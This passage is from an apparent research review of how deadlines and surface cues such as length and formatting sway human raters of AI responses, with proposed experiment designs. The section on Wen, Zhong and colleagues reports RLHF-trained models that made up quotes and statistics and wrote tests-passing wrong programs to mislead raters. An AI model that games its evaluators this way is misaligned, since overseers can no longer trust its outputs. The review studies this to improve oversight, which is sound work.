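| Lexicographic, formatting first | 2 reads, 1 comparison | 3 | Yes | B |

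A rater with 50 steps can finish only the last two rules, and both pick B, the worse response. When all attributes took equally long to read, the accuracy-first rule took 3 steps and was the obvious choice for a rater in a hurry. Now it takes more than three times as many steps as a weighted sum of every attribute except accuracy.

The rater who leaves out accuracy still weights and adds the other attributes, but surface features now count for more in her total. Formatting's share of the weight rises from 10% to about 18%, and it would reach 40% if following instructions also took too long to judge. A hurried rater can therefore come to rely on surface features just by skipping what is slow to check.

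She chooses B, but so would someone who only glanced at the headings. The two raters would choose differently if A and B swapped their formatting scores, so that A had 9 and B had 3. The rater who weighs the three quick attributes would still choose B, by 3.45 to 3.30, but the rater who starts with formatting would choose A.

The result also depends on the assumption that reading accuracy takes 30 steps per response. If it took 14 or fewer, the rater could finish the full weighted sum within 50 steps. At 15 to 24, she could no longer finish the sum but could still finish the accuracy-first rule, so hurry would push her towards the most important attribute, as the classic account predicts. At 25 or more, she couldn't compare the responses on accuracy. The two accounts of hurried choice may therefore both be right, but for attributes that take different amounts of time to read.

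She could still choose correctly by checking only one response. If she rejects anything that scores below 5 for accuracy and happens to check B first, she learns after 31 steps that B fails, so she picks A. If she checks A first, it passes, and she has 19 steps left, too few to check B.

A rater who ignores accuracy will prefer B in this pair, because B is less accurate but better in every way that a rater can judge quickly. Skipping the fact-checking does the most harm in pairs like this one. If accurate responses also tend to be clearer and to follow instructions better, a rater who skips it would usually pick the right one anyway.

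## Experiments on judging human-written messages with little time or effort

The rater in the last example ran out of time to check accuracy, but she could still read the scores for the other attributes. A written message doesn't come with scores, so a reader in a hurry has to guess its quality from other cues. Psychologists who study persuasion have long asked which cues people use when they don't read closely. In a typical experiment, students read a text that argues against their opinion, and the researchers measure how much their opinion changes.

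### Close reading and rules of thumb

Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, distinguished two ways of judging a message. In systematic processing, the reader works through and evaluates the arguments. In heuristic processing, she relies on a simple rule, such as that experts are usually right. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo made a similar distinction between a central route to persuasion, based on the arguments, and a peripheral route, based on cues such as who is speaking.

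One such rule is that longer messages are stronger. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, suggest that people learn it from experience. If the strong messages a person has come across were mostly longer and more detailed than the weak ones, she may come to assume that the rule holds in general. She would then find a long message more convincing even if she had not judged its content.

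Chaiken's explanation of when people rely on rules of thumb closely resembles the effort-accuracy account. She proposes that people read closely when being right matters more to them than saving effort, because a rule of thumb will sometimes lead them to accept a wrong conclusion or reject a right one.

According to *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2012), close reading requires ability as well as motivation, and ability includes having enough knowledge and enough time. A rater might judge an answer by its length because she has two minutes, because she doesn't care, or because she knows too little about the subject to tell a good answer from a bad one. More time would help in the first case and might do nothing in the others.

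### Readers with little at stake

The best-known experiments varied motivation. Chaiken had students read an interview with a university administrator who argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should switch to trimesters. He praised undergraduates in one version and insulted them in the other, and he gave either six arguments or two. Some students expected to discuss his topic at a later session, which gave them a reason to judge it accurately, while others expected to discuss a different topic. Chaiken analyzed data from 183 students.

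Students who expected to discuss the topic changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the administrator's likability made no difference. The other students moved further towards the administrator's position when the administrator was likable, regardless of the number of arguments. A second experiment put the two influences in conflict, much like the conflict problems in research on decision rules. Students with little at stake were more persuaded by one argument from a likable person than by five from an unlikable one, while those with more at stake were slightly more persuaded by the five arguments.

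Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found a similar pattern with magazine advertisements. Argument quality had more influence on students who were highly involved with the product, while those who were not were influenced more by whether the endorsers were sports celebrities or average citizens. In *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994), people who thought their task unimportant relied entirely on the credibility of the source, whether the arguments were strong, weak or ambiguous.

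All of these experiments manipulated how much the reader cared. Chaiken secretly recorded how long students spent reading as a measure of effort, but she set no time limit.

These experiments also leave it unclear whether people use the number of arguments as a surface cue. Chaiken's less motivated students ignored whether a message had two arguments or six. But according to Wood and colleagues, Petty and Cacioppo reported in 1984 that people who seemed to be following simple rules agreed more with nine arguments than with three. Nine arguments may be harder to overlook than six, or Chaiken's students may have found the administrator's manners an easier cue. The number of arguments is also a poor test of whether length matters, because adding arguments adds reasons as well as length.

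According to *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002), many researchers have confirmed the central finding that highly involved people find strong arguments more persuasive than weak ones, using Petty and Cacioppo's own research material. Repeating an experiment with the same texts can't show that the result holds for other texts. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, add that the original research did not separate two ways an argument can be strong, by promising a more desirable result or by making the result seem more probable.

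Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, raise a more basic objection, that there may be only one way of processing a message, not two. Chaiken's materials show why the question is hard to settle. The administrator's remarks about undergraduates took up a few sentences and came before his arguments. A student who lost interest halfway would have been influenced much more by the remarks than by the arguments, even if she was only filtering and treated both as the same kind of evidence. All but four students could state the administrator's position afterwards, but this doesn't show that they took in the arguments, because the position also came before them.

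### The same arguments at two lengths

Wood and colleagues tested length more directly by writing a long and a short version of each argument with essentially the same information. The long arguments averaged about 160 words, the strong short ones 83, and the weak short ones 71. In an earlier test, readers had rated the long and short versions as about equally strong and easy to follow.

The topic was environmental preservation, which almost all of the 120 students favored. One to two weeks before the main session, they had two minutes to list facts they believed about it and two minutes to list times they had acted on it. The researchers used the number of items listed as a measure of knowledge and divided the students into three groups by that number. Each student then read an interview in which a biology graduate student gave three arguments against preservation. The arguments were either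 all strong or all weak, and either all long or all short.

The table gives the students' opinions afterwards on a scale from 1 to 15, where a higher number means they had moved further towards the graduate student's position. Their average beforehand was 2.2. Each cell is the unweighted average of the two relevant group means that Wood and colleagues report.

| Students' knowledge | Long arguments | Short arguments | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
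|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little (39 students) | 5.4 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Some (41) | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Much (40) | 3.5 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

Students with little knowledge moved about 1.5 points further after the long arguments (p < .05), and argument strength had no significant effect on them. Students with much knowledge were affected by argument strength (p < .05) but not by length.

The evidence for this apparent reversal is weaker than it looks in the table. The test of whether length mattered more to one group than another was not significant (p < .17), and each combination of knowledge, length and strength had only 8 to 14 students. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that length swayed uninformed readers, but only suggestive evidence that knowledge protects against this.

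When the researchers asked them directly, students with little knowledge rated the validity of the strong arguments at 10.5 out of 15 and the weak ones at 6.4. That gap is nearly as wide as the one among the best-informed students, but the less-informed students' opinions didn't reflect it. Wood and colleagues note the same pattern in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981). So a person can notice that a text is poor and still side with it. The difference may have been easy to notice here, since the strong arguments cited sources like the *Wall Street Journal* and one of the weak ones relied on a friend's father who was on the board of a car company.

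The students also rated the graduate student as more of an expert when his answers were long (p = .05), and this effect did not differ significantly between the groups. Length therefore seems to have made him look more expert even to readers whose opinions it did not change.

The students in this experiment were not under time pressure, and they already differed in how much they knew about preservation. In a pretest, people who listed more about preservation also cared more about it (r = .51), so the students with little knowledge were probably less motivated too. Wood and colleagues checked whether these students were less engaged in general. How much a student could list about another topic, psychological research, did not predict how far her opinion on preservation moved, which suggests that the difference was specific to the topic. An engaged rater who knows nothing about tax law may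 be in the same position as the students with little knowledge when she compares two answers about tax, however much time she has, unless she can look things up.

The students also read one message each, while a rater sees two responses side by side, where a difference in length is much easier to notice.

### Grading in a hurry

Kruglanski and Freund (1983) manipulated time pressure in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*. Their three experiments, with 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers, tested whether people in a hurry settle on a judgment early and stop considering alternatives.

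In *The Psychology of Closed Mindedness* (2004), Kruglanski describes an experiment in which trainee teachers in Israel graded a composition supposedly written by an eighth grader. They all read the same text, but for some the author's name was Blumenthal, which suggests a European (Ashkenazi) family, and for others it was Aboutbul, which suggests a Middle Eastern or North African (Sephardi) one. Israeli stereotypes about academic ability favored Ashkenazi students. The name influenced grades more when the trainees were under time pressure and less when they expected to be held accountable for the grades they gave.

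The name took almost no time to read and gave no information about the quality of the composition, so this result is closely relevant to the concern about hurried raters. But a name is a cue about the writer, and Kruglanski and Freund did not vary the length of the text.

People who learn several things about a stranger tend to give too much weight to what they learn first. Another experiment found that this tendency grew under time pressure and shrank when people had to justify themselves. Freund, Kruglanski and Shpitzajzen replicated the finding in *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy*, which reports that all three of their experiments "strongly confirmed" the hypotheses. Later work found that the tendency was also stronger in tired people. Kruglanski co-authored most of these replications, so they are less independent than their number suggests.

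Kruglanski argues that time pressure, like tiredness, noise and a dull task, makes people want a firm answer, almost any answer. This makes it harder to separate the effects of little time from those of little motivation, since a deadline would reduce both how much a reader can think and how much she wants to. The effect of accountability supports his view, because having to justify a grade doesn't give people more time.

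He also argues that time pressure doesn't favor any particular cue. In a 1999 study by Chiu and colleagues, Chinese and American participants read about cattle that broke out and hit a farmer. Without much time pressure, the two groups explained the event similarly. Under high time pressure, Chinese participants attributed it more strongly to the animals' nature when the whole herd had escaped, and Americans did so more strongly when a single bull had. Each group apparently used the kind of explanation that came to mind first. If that is right, a hurried rater will judge by length only if length comes to mind first. It may well do so, because she can see a response's length before she reads it, and in the choices between money now and money later, an attribute had considerably more influence when people considered it earlier.

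Studies disagree about how time pressure affects confidence. Kruglanski cites work in which it made people more sure of their judgments, which he attributes to their having thought of fewer alternatives. In Christensen-Szalanski's experiment, a deadline made people less confident. His participants knew of a better method that they had no time to use, whereas people who seize on their first idea may not realize that they have missed anything. If raters are more like the people who seize on their first idea, asking them how sure they are won't identify the rushed comparisons.

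### What sways people who mark essays

Researchers have found that essay markers, whose job is much like a rater's, are influenced by several things that have little to do with content. ACT (1993), the American testing organization, reviews studies in which handwriting changed the grades of essays with similar content. In one, by Huck and Bounds, markers with neat handwriting gave neat essays higher grades, but markers with messy handwriting did not. Neatness in a handwritten essay is roughly comparable to formatting in an AI response, and the result suggests that such a cue influences some people but not others. In another study, markers who had been led to expect a good student graded more generously.

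Gardiner (2004), in *Composition Evaluation as an Unfolding Process*, found that markers in large-scale essay assessments were susceptible to their first impressions. When they assessed a portfolio of several essays under well-controlled conditions, however, they withheld judgment until they had weighed each essay, and they averaged the essays' quality fairly accurately. People can therefore avoid the influence of first impressions, at least when the task makes them judge the parts separately.

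Judging parts separately doesn't prevent every error. Klein (2002), in *The failure of a decision support system*, gave 60 teachers 31 compositions that specialists had all graded at 80%. The teachers graded each composition as a whole and later against six criteria. With both methods, grades rose as the teachers worked through the pile, which Klein attributes to mental fatigue. Fatigue differs from a deadline, and it would do less harm in comparisons, because a marker who has become more generous to both texts still prefers the same one. Since the specialists had given every composition the same grade, Klein's results can't show whether tired teachers also began to favor the longer ones.

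### When length is a good sign

Judging a message by its length isn't necessarily a mistake. Wood and colleagues put the same information in their long and short arguments, so length didn't indicate quality in their experiment. Elsewhere, a longer answer may often be better because the writer knew more or took more care.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that the longer of two responses is the better one in 65 pairs out of 100, that a rater's hurried reading picks out the better one in 60 out of 100, and that the two kinds of error are unrelated. When her reading favors the shorter response, the odds that the longer one is better are

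(.65 / .35) × (.40 / .60) ≈ 1.24

to 1, or about 55%. She should choose the longer response every time, whatever she thinks of the content. If she has time to check, and her reading is then right 90 times in 100, the odds fall to (.65 / .35) × (.10 / .90), about .21 to 1, and she should follow her reading every time. Her choices would look as if she had switched to a simpler rule, but she would have made the same calculation both times, with a less reliable reading when she was in a hurry.

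The rater is right 65% of the time if she always chooses the longer response and 60% if she trusts her hurried reading, so going by length is sensible if hers is the only vote. A company that collects many votes would prefer her to trust her reading. If raters each followed their own hurried reading and their errors were independent, a majority of three would be right about 65% of the time, and a majority of nine 73%. Raters who all went by length would vote the same way, so their majority would be right only 65% of the time, however many of them there were.

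The rule also depends on the longer response being better in 65 pairs out of 100. A rater may have learned from essays and textbooks that longer texts tend to be better, and then apply this to texts from a source where it isn't true. If a developer trains a model on the choices of raters who favor length, the model may learn to write more without being more accurate. If the longer response were then better in only 55 pairs out of 100, even the rater's hurried reading would be more accurate than the rule, but she could not find this out unless someone told her which responses were right.

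## Experiments on raters with limited time

A rater who judges responses by length may do so because she is in a hurry, or she may always judge that way. The persuasion experiments never combined a deadline with texts of different lengths. To learn how a deadline affects people who compare AI responses, researchers would have to give raters different amounts of time and compare their choices.

### What a decisive experiment needs

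To measure the effect of time pressure, researchers would have to assign time limits at random, because the time people choose to spend depends on the person and the texts. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people judging whether content was true were right 74% of the time when they took longer than 34 seconds and 67% when they were quicker. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), accuracy was close to chance in the quickest quarter of choices between two texts. But the slower judgments may have come from more careful people, who would have done better than the others even with less time.

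The researchers would also have to know which response is better, and they can't learn that from other hurried raters. They could use questions with checkable answers, or ask experts who have plenty of time.

Finally, they would need both agree pairs, where the better response also has the surface cue, such as greater length, and conflict pairs, where the worse response has it. The cleanest way to get both is to write a long and a short version of each response with the same information, as Wood and colleagues did for arguments. Some raters would then see the better response in its long version and others in its short version. If the researchers just sorted existing pairs by length, the conflict pairs might be harder for other reasons, such as a smaller difference in quality.

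A time limit also has to be short enough to affect raters. Raters in *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, took about 180 seconds per comparison, with a standard deviation of 79 seconds, so a five-minute limit would have affected few of them and a one-minute limit nearly all. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), a simple choice between two long responses to a difficult question took 419 seconds on average. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that collected comparisons to train reward models, raters took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair. The same limit could rush raters on one of these tasks but not on another, so it would make more sense to set the limit as a fraction of the time unhurried raters need for the same pairs.

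### Telling noise from a shift to surface cues

Suppose q measures how strongly a rater's choices follow the quality of the responses, and s how strongly they follow the surface cue. Her log-odds of choosing the better response are then

q + s, when quality and the surface cue agree

q − s, when they conflict

Log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the rater chooses the better response. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, and log-odds of 2 to 88%. The Bradley–Terry model uses the same logistic curve. The table gives invented values for an unhurried rater and for three ways a deadline could affect her.

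| Rater | q | s | Right on agree pairs | Right on conflict pairs | s/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 2 | .5 | 92% | 82% | .25 |
| Hurried, only noisier | 1 | .25 | 78% | 68% | .25 |
| Hurried, judges quality less well | 1 | .5 | 82% | 62% | .5 |
| Hurried, moves to surface cues | 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% | 1 |

The rater who is only noisier is now half as sensitive to everything, as Olschewski and Rieskamp's model would predict if θ doubled. The next rater picks up less of the content but gives length the same weight as before. The last rater also picks up less of the content, and she gives length more weight than before.

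Accuracy on conflict pairs falls in all three cases, so that fall alone doesn't show which change took place. A rater who flips a coin and one who moves to surface cues both get 50% of the conflict pairs right, but the coin flipper gets 50% of the agree pairs right and the other rater gets 88%. Researchers can use accuracy on both kinds of pairs to calculate q, which is half the sum of the two log-odds, and s, which is half their difference. The ratio s/q stays the same if the rater has only become noisier and rises if surface cues have gained influence relative to quality. Occasional guessing can't produce that rise. If the unhurried rater guessed on 30% of the pairs, she would get 80% of the agree pairs and 72% of the conflict pairs right, and the ratio would fall slightly, to about .18.

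Overall accuracy can be misleading. Suppose the longer response is the better one in 80 of 100 pairs. The rater who is only noisier would be right 76% of the time, and the one who switches to surface cues and always picks the longer response would be right 80% of the time. A company that checked only overall accuracy would conclude that the second rater copes better with the deadline, although collecting more votes wouldn't cancel out her kind of error.

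*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports a similar problem with AI models that judge answers about images. The judges were right more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of the pairs, but only slightly more often than chance when it was misleading in half of them. The paper measures length bias as a judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is better minus its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is. This is reasonable for comparing judges of similar accuracy, but it would mislead in a study of time pressure. With q = 4 and s = 1, a rater is right on 99% of the first kind of pair and 95% of the second, a gap of 4 percentage points. If she only becomes noisier, so that q and s both halve, the gap grows to 11 points. Her bias would seem to have more than doubled, even though s/q is still .25.

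A higher ratio doesn't show which rule the rater used, either. It would rise whether the rater skipped only the fact-checking or looked only at length. To tell these two apart, researchers would need more pairs in which the quick attributes conflict, like the earlier pair in which A and B swap formatting scores.

This experiment would not need to be large. With 200 agree pairs and 200 conflict pairs for each time limit, the margin of error on s would be about .25 if the judgments were independent. That is enough to distinguish a rater who moves to surface cues from a noisier one, but barely enough to distinguish her from one who judges quality less well. At three minutes per comparison, 400 unhurried judgments take 20 hours. Judgments by the same rater are not fully independent, so the researchers would need several dozen raters and probably more judgments.

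### Studies with one limit for everyone

The best-known study of raters with limited time is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). It tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback teaches a model to be right or only to look right. It used two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve coding problems.

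The raters were 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 students who knew Python well. The readers could see the passage and had 3 minutes to decide which answer was correct. The programmers had 10 minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could write tests and run it. Other people had already worked out the right answers without a time limit. Raters judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which.

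| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before → after training | All judgments that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, model of ratings made without a time limit | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, model of Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models barely became more accurate, but raters accepted their outputs more often. After the first kind of training, raters judged the answers wrongly 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

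The readers had three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. They used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so the extra errors didn't come from less effort.

Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so the study can't show how many of these errors were due to lack of time. People without a limit had found the right answers to the same questions, but they had not been shown a model's argument for a wrong answer. The raters also judged one output at a time, and the researchers did not vary length or formatting separately from content.

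The study does provide evidence that the problem can arise without hurried labeling. The first reward model imitated people who had been told to do their best without time constraints, and the share of wrong answers that raters accepted still rose by 24 percentage points. It rose by about the same amount when the reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes. In both cases, though, the raters who accepted the wrong answers had a deadline.

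Training also seems to have made the outputs harder to check. After training, the question-answering model made up quotes and statistics that raters found more convincing, and it contradicted itself less often. Wrong programs written after training had fewer helper functions and a more complex structure, so raters found them harder to follow. Raters therefore probably needed more time to judge accuracy, but their deadline stayed the same.

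Other recent studies also give every rater the same limit. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), raters who judged AI answers to legal tasks were to spend at most 20 minutes on each evaluation, even if they felt they needed more. They could not declare a tie, and the instructions told them to go with a slight preference even if the choice felt like a coin toss. *HREF* set no deadline and allowed ties, which raters declared in 4.9% of cases. A study of time pressure should therefore allow ties or at least ask raters how sure they are, because forced choices hide the difference between a weak preference and none.

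In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a red border appeared around the answer box after 10 minutes. This limit was the same for every question, so the study can't show what effect a shorter one would have had. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) comes closer to testing this by varying the length of the AI answers that people judged for correctness, but it set no time limit. The paper points out that longer answers necessarily took more time to read, so the effects of length and reading time can't be separated. It suggests limiting the time in future work.

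Five queries of a large preprint archive and one of the open web found no experiment that varied the time limit for people comparing AI responses. The search did not cover PubMed, or human-computer interaction journals and conferences outside the archive, so such an experiment may exist.

### Varying the limit for search results

The closest experiments predate chat models. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to judge whether documents were relevant to a search topic, and reported in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* that limiting the time improved the quality of the judgments. Maddalena's doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, describes the four experiments in detail.

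The documents were mostly news articles, and workers rated each one as not relevant, marginally relevant, relevant or highly relevant. Trained assessors had already rated the same documents on the same scale. The researchers combined several workers' ratings by majority vote and used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement with the assessors. Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

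The first experiment had no time limit. The second let workers see each document for at most 30, 15, 7 or 3 seconds and used different topics. The third used the original documents again, with a maximum of 15 or 30 seconds. In the fourth, each document stayed on the screen for an exact time, and workers could not answer until that time had passed.

| Experiment | Time per document | Kappa, US workers | Kappa, workers in India |
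|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No limit | .50 | .47 |
| 2, other topics | At most 30 seconds | .43 | .40 |
| 2, other topics | At most 15 seconds | .52 | .43 |
| 2, other topics | At most 7 seconds | .51 | .36 |
| 2, other topics | At most 3 seconds | .39 | .35 |
| 3 | At most 30 seconds | .47 | .48 |
| 3 | At most 15 seconds | .49 | .50 |
| 4 | Exactly 6 seconds | .54 | .38 |
| 4 | Exactly 25 seconds | .54 | .53 |
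| 4 | Exactly 30 seconds | .61 | .50 |
| 4 | Exactly 50 seconds | .48 | .49 |

Workers in the second experiment always started with the 30-second documents and finished with the 3-second ones. In the first experiment, people's first two judgments tended to be worse than later ones, so the poor result at 30 seconds may come from inexperience. The researchers chose this order to let people get used to shorter times, but it makes the effects of time and practice impossible to separate.

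The third experiment, which used the same documents as the first, is the fairest test of a maximum time. Kappa hardly changed, at .47 to .50 with a limit and .47 and .50 without one. Agreement with an older set of yes-or-no labels improved a little more at 15 seconds, although the thesis overstates that gain by using a lower baseline than the first experiment's majority votes.

The improvement appears mainly in the fourth experiment, and time pressure probably did not cause it. Workers without a limit took a median of 13 seconds per document, and three quarters of their judgments took less than about 27 seconds. Showing each document for 25 or 30 seconds therefore cut short only about the slowest quarter of judgments and made most workers look longer than they would have chosen to. Short minimum times might also help raters of AI responses, though a rater can wait without reading.

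The fourth experiment also kept the total paid time per document at 150 seconds, so the researchers collected 25 votes at 6 seconds each, 5 at 30 seconds, or 3 at 50 seconds. For US workers, 25 votes at 6 seconds agreed with the assessors slightly better than 3 votes at 50 seconds, while the reverse was true for workers in India. Kappa also rose and fell between neighboring times, so the best time is less certain than the recommendation of 25 to 30 seconds suggests.

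The first experiment shows again why researchers need to assign the time. Judgments that took longer than about 30 seconds agreed less with the assessors, while in *Interrupting the Chain* the slower judgments were better. Some of the slow workers in the earlier study were probably distracted by something else.

Maddalena's experiments partly meet two of the three requirements. The time limits varied, although the comparison with unlimited time is across separate experiments, and the researchers had independent labels. But workers rated one document at a time, and the analysis doesn't separate surface cues from quality. The first two experiments included both long and short documents at each level of relevance, so the analysis could have partly separated the two by testing whether hurried workers were more likely to overrate long irrelevant documents. The thesis reports agreement by time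 limit, topic and country, but not whether length affected the ratings. It does find that judging time was unrelated to document length, which suggests that people did not read the long documents in full.

Agreement was lowest on the two technical topics, carbon monoxide poisoning and eye damage from ultraviolet light. Maddalena suggests that short limits may suit general topics better than scientific ones, where the average worker finds relevance harder to judge. Checking an AI response for accuracy is usually more like judging the technical topics.

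*Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024) also varied how long people could see an image they were labeling, removing it after 100, 1,000 or 2,500 milliseconds. People can recognize a picture at a glance but can't take in an argument that quickly, so results for images would be weak evidence about reading two long answers.

### Taking advice in a hurry

Another line of research gives people an AI system's advice and too little time to decide. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varies both whether people have enough time and when they get access to an AI model. It cites a 2023 study by Cao, Gomez and Huang on time pressure in different phases of a decision with AI support. These experiments assign the amount of time, but their participants face a different choice from a rater's. A person with advice can accept it without checking, and she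 will then be right as often as the AI is. A rater has to choose between two AI responses, so trusting AI in general doesn't help her. Experiments on advice can therefore show that hurried people check less, but not what they do instead when they have to compare responses.

### Making checking cheaper

If hurried raters neglect accuracy because it takes too long to judge, a tool that speeds up that judgment should help. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested one such tool under a time limit in *HoT*. They had AI models mark the key facts in a question and the parts of the answer that relied on them, then showed the marks as colored highlights so readers could quickly match each statement to the facts behind it.

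The 63 students in the experiment each judged whether 10 AI answers to math and reading questions were correct, with at most 2 minutes per answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. The researchers randomly assigned each student to see answers with or without highlights.

| Answers shown | Average time | Right when the AI was correct | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| With highlights | 47 seconds | 84% | 55% |
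| Without highlights | 62 seconds | 79% | 72% |

Students with highlights were faster but accepted many more wrong answers. The formula for agree and conflict pairs also works here if s stands for a general pull towards accepting an answer, which agrees with the truth when the AI is correct and conflicts with it when the AI is wrong. With highlights, q falls from about 1.13 to .94 and s rises from about .18 to .75. The highlights made students more willing to accept any answer, as one would expect of a surface cue that looks like evidence, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

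Students varied a lot, so the small fall in q may be due to chance, and chance could easily have produced the gain on correct answers. The loss on wrong answers is harder to attribute to chance, but part of it could come from how the experiment handled missing verdicts. If a time-out counted as a verdict of "incorrect", the slower group without highlights would have gained accuracy on wrong answers just by running out of time.

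Nguyen and colleagues expect highlights to help overall, because AI models are usually right. By their figures, highlights raise accuracy when more than about 75% of the answers are correct and lower it otherwise. This overall benefit matters less for a rater, who has to find the better of two responses and whose mistakes go into training the next model. If both responses have highlights, the effects may cancel out, but if only one does, that response will probably look better supported than it is.

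This experiment doesn't show that easier checking helps more when time is short, since every student had the same limit. The average times were well below 2 minutes, so most students were probably not pressed for time. *HANSEL* (2026) similarly compares two interfaces for checking the answers of AI agents that browse the web, with a limit of 5 minutes for each task. To test the idea, researchers would have to vary both the tool and the limit, and measure whether the tool lowers s/q more for raters with less time.

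Tools that only point to evidence also differ from tools that test an answer. The programmers in the study by Wen and colleagues could run the code, a quick check that doesn't depend on how the program looks. But this check lost much of its value once the model was trained on a similar reward. Raters in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote, whereas wrong programs from before training had typically failed the first.

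## How much length, formatting and confident tone sway raters

Most of what researchers know about surface cues comes from raters who worked at their own pace. Those studies give an idea of how strongly length, formatting and tone sway raters without a deadline, but they can't show what a deadline does.

### Longer responses

The simplest measure is how often the longer of two responses is preferred. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, calculated it for three data sets used to train reward models. In WebGPT, where people chose between long answers to open-ended questions, the longer answer won 55.7% of the time. It won 59.6% of the time among forum answers ranked by upvotes, and 63.1% in a set with automatically generated preferences. Only the WebGPT figure describes people rating AI responses.

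Estimates from chat data are similar. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports a 2025 estimate in which an AI model applied the principle that longer is better. Its choices matched 57.1% of people's choices on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM, another collection of human feedback on chat models.

Raters who choose the longer response slightly more than half the time may favor length, or the longer responses may be better more often. The unhurried rater from the invented example with agree and conflict pairs (q = 2, s = .5) would choose the longer response about 55% of the time if it were better in half of the pairs. A rater with the same q and no length bias would choose it just as often if it were better in 57% of the pairs.

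Training can also amplify a small preference for longer answers in people's choices. On the WebGPT data, the reward model matched people's choices 61.5% of the time, about six points more often than always picking the longer answer would. Among eight answers to the same question, its scores correlated with length at .72. Reinforcement learning with this reward model increased the average answer from 100 tokens to 230. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. When they balanced the data so that longer answers did not win more often, the correlation with length disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, little better than guessing.

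These were small models from 2023, and newer training methods may give different results. Still, if a deadline made raters favor longer answers only slightly more, a model trained on their choices could write much longer answers.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, measures quality alongside length. It analyzes 26,804 choices between AI answers to clinical questions, made by at least 736 clinicians who didn't know which model had written each answer. The clinicians also scored the answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness.

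Elhassan and colleagues then tried to predict the choices from three groups of features, one group at a time. One group contained the accuracy and harmlessness scores, another recorded whether the answer refused or escalated the case, and the third contained surface features. They measured how well each group did with

pseudo-R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the fitted model / log-likelihood of a coin flip)

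which is 0 if the features don't help and approaches 1 if they predict every choice with near certainty. On this scale, knowing only that people choose the longer answer 55.7% of the time is worth about .01. Surface features explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than accuracy and harmlessness did, and refusals and escalation explained almost nothing.

This doesn't show that the clinicians judged mostly by appearance, because the surface group included their own scores for clarity and completeness, where available, as well as length. A clinician has to read an answer to know whether it is complete, and a complete answer is usually better. The clinicians may also have scored an answer as clearer because they already liked it. And because Elhassan and colleagues tested each group separately, both groups would seem to explain the same choices if longer answers also tended to be more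 accurate.

The comparison of whole models has a similar weakness. Clinicians preferred GPT-OSS 120B to every other model, yet 18.4% of its accuracy ratings were −1 or lower, meaning a clinically meaningful failure. For DeepSeek-Chat, which ranked third, 3.3% were. But the models did not all answer the same cases, so some of the gap may be because GPT-OSS 120B was given harder questions.

Edited pairs like those of Wood and colleagues are a cleaner test. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes such a test for AI models that act as judges. In 50 pairs, one response is a padded version of the other, with more detail but no new facts. In another 25, one is a thorough response and the other is the same response cut to about 40% of its length. A judge that goes only by length picks the longer response every time, while one that goes only by quality prefers the thorough response to the cut one but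 has no reason to prefer the padded version.

The same pairs would work with human raters, and the padded ones would be more useful. If the two versions are equally good, q drops out of the formula and s can be calculated from the share of raters who pick the longer one. With s = .5, that share would be 62%. The cut pairs are less useful because they are all agree pairs, so a rater who always picks the longer response gets them right. A response cut short may also look unfinished, which is itself a surface cue.

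Unless the paired responses are edited to differ only in length, a link between length and choice can come from other differences between the models. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology each judged 60 pairs of short stories. One story in each pair came from a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem before answering, and the other came from a model in the same family without that training.

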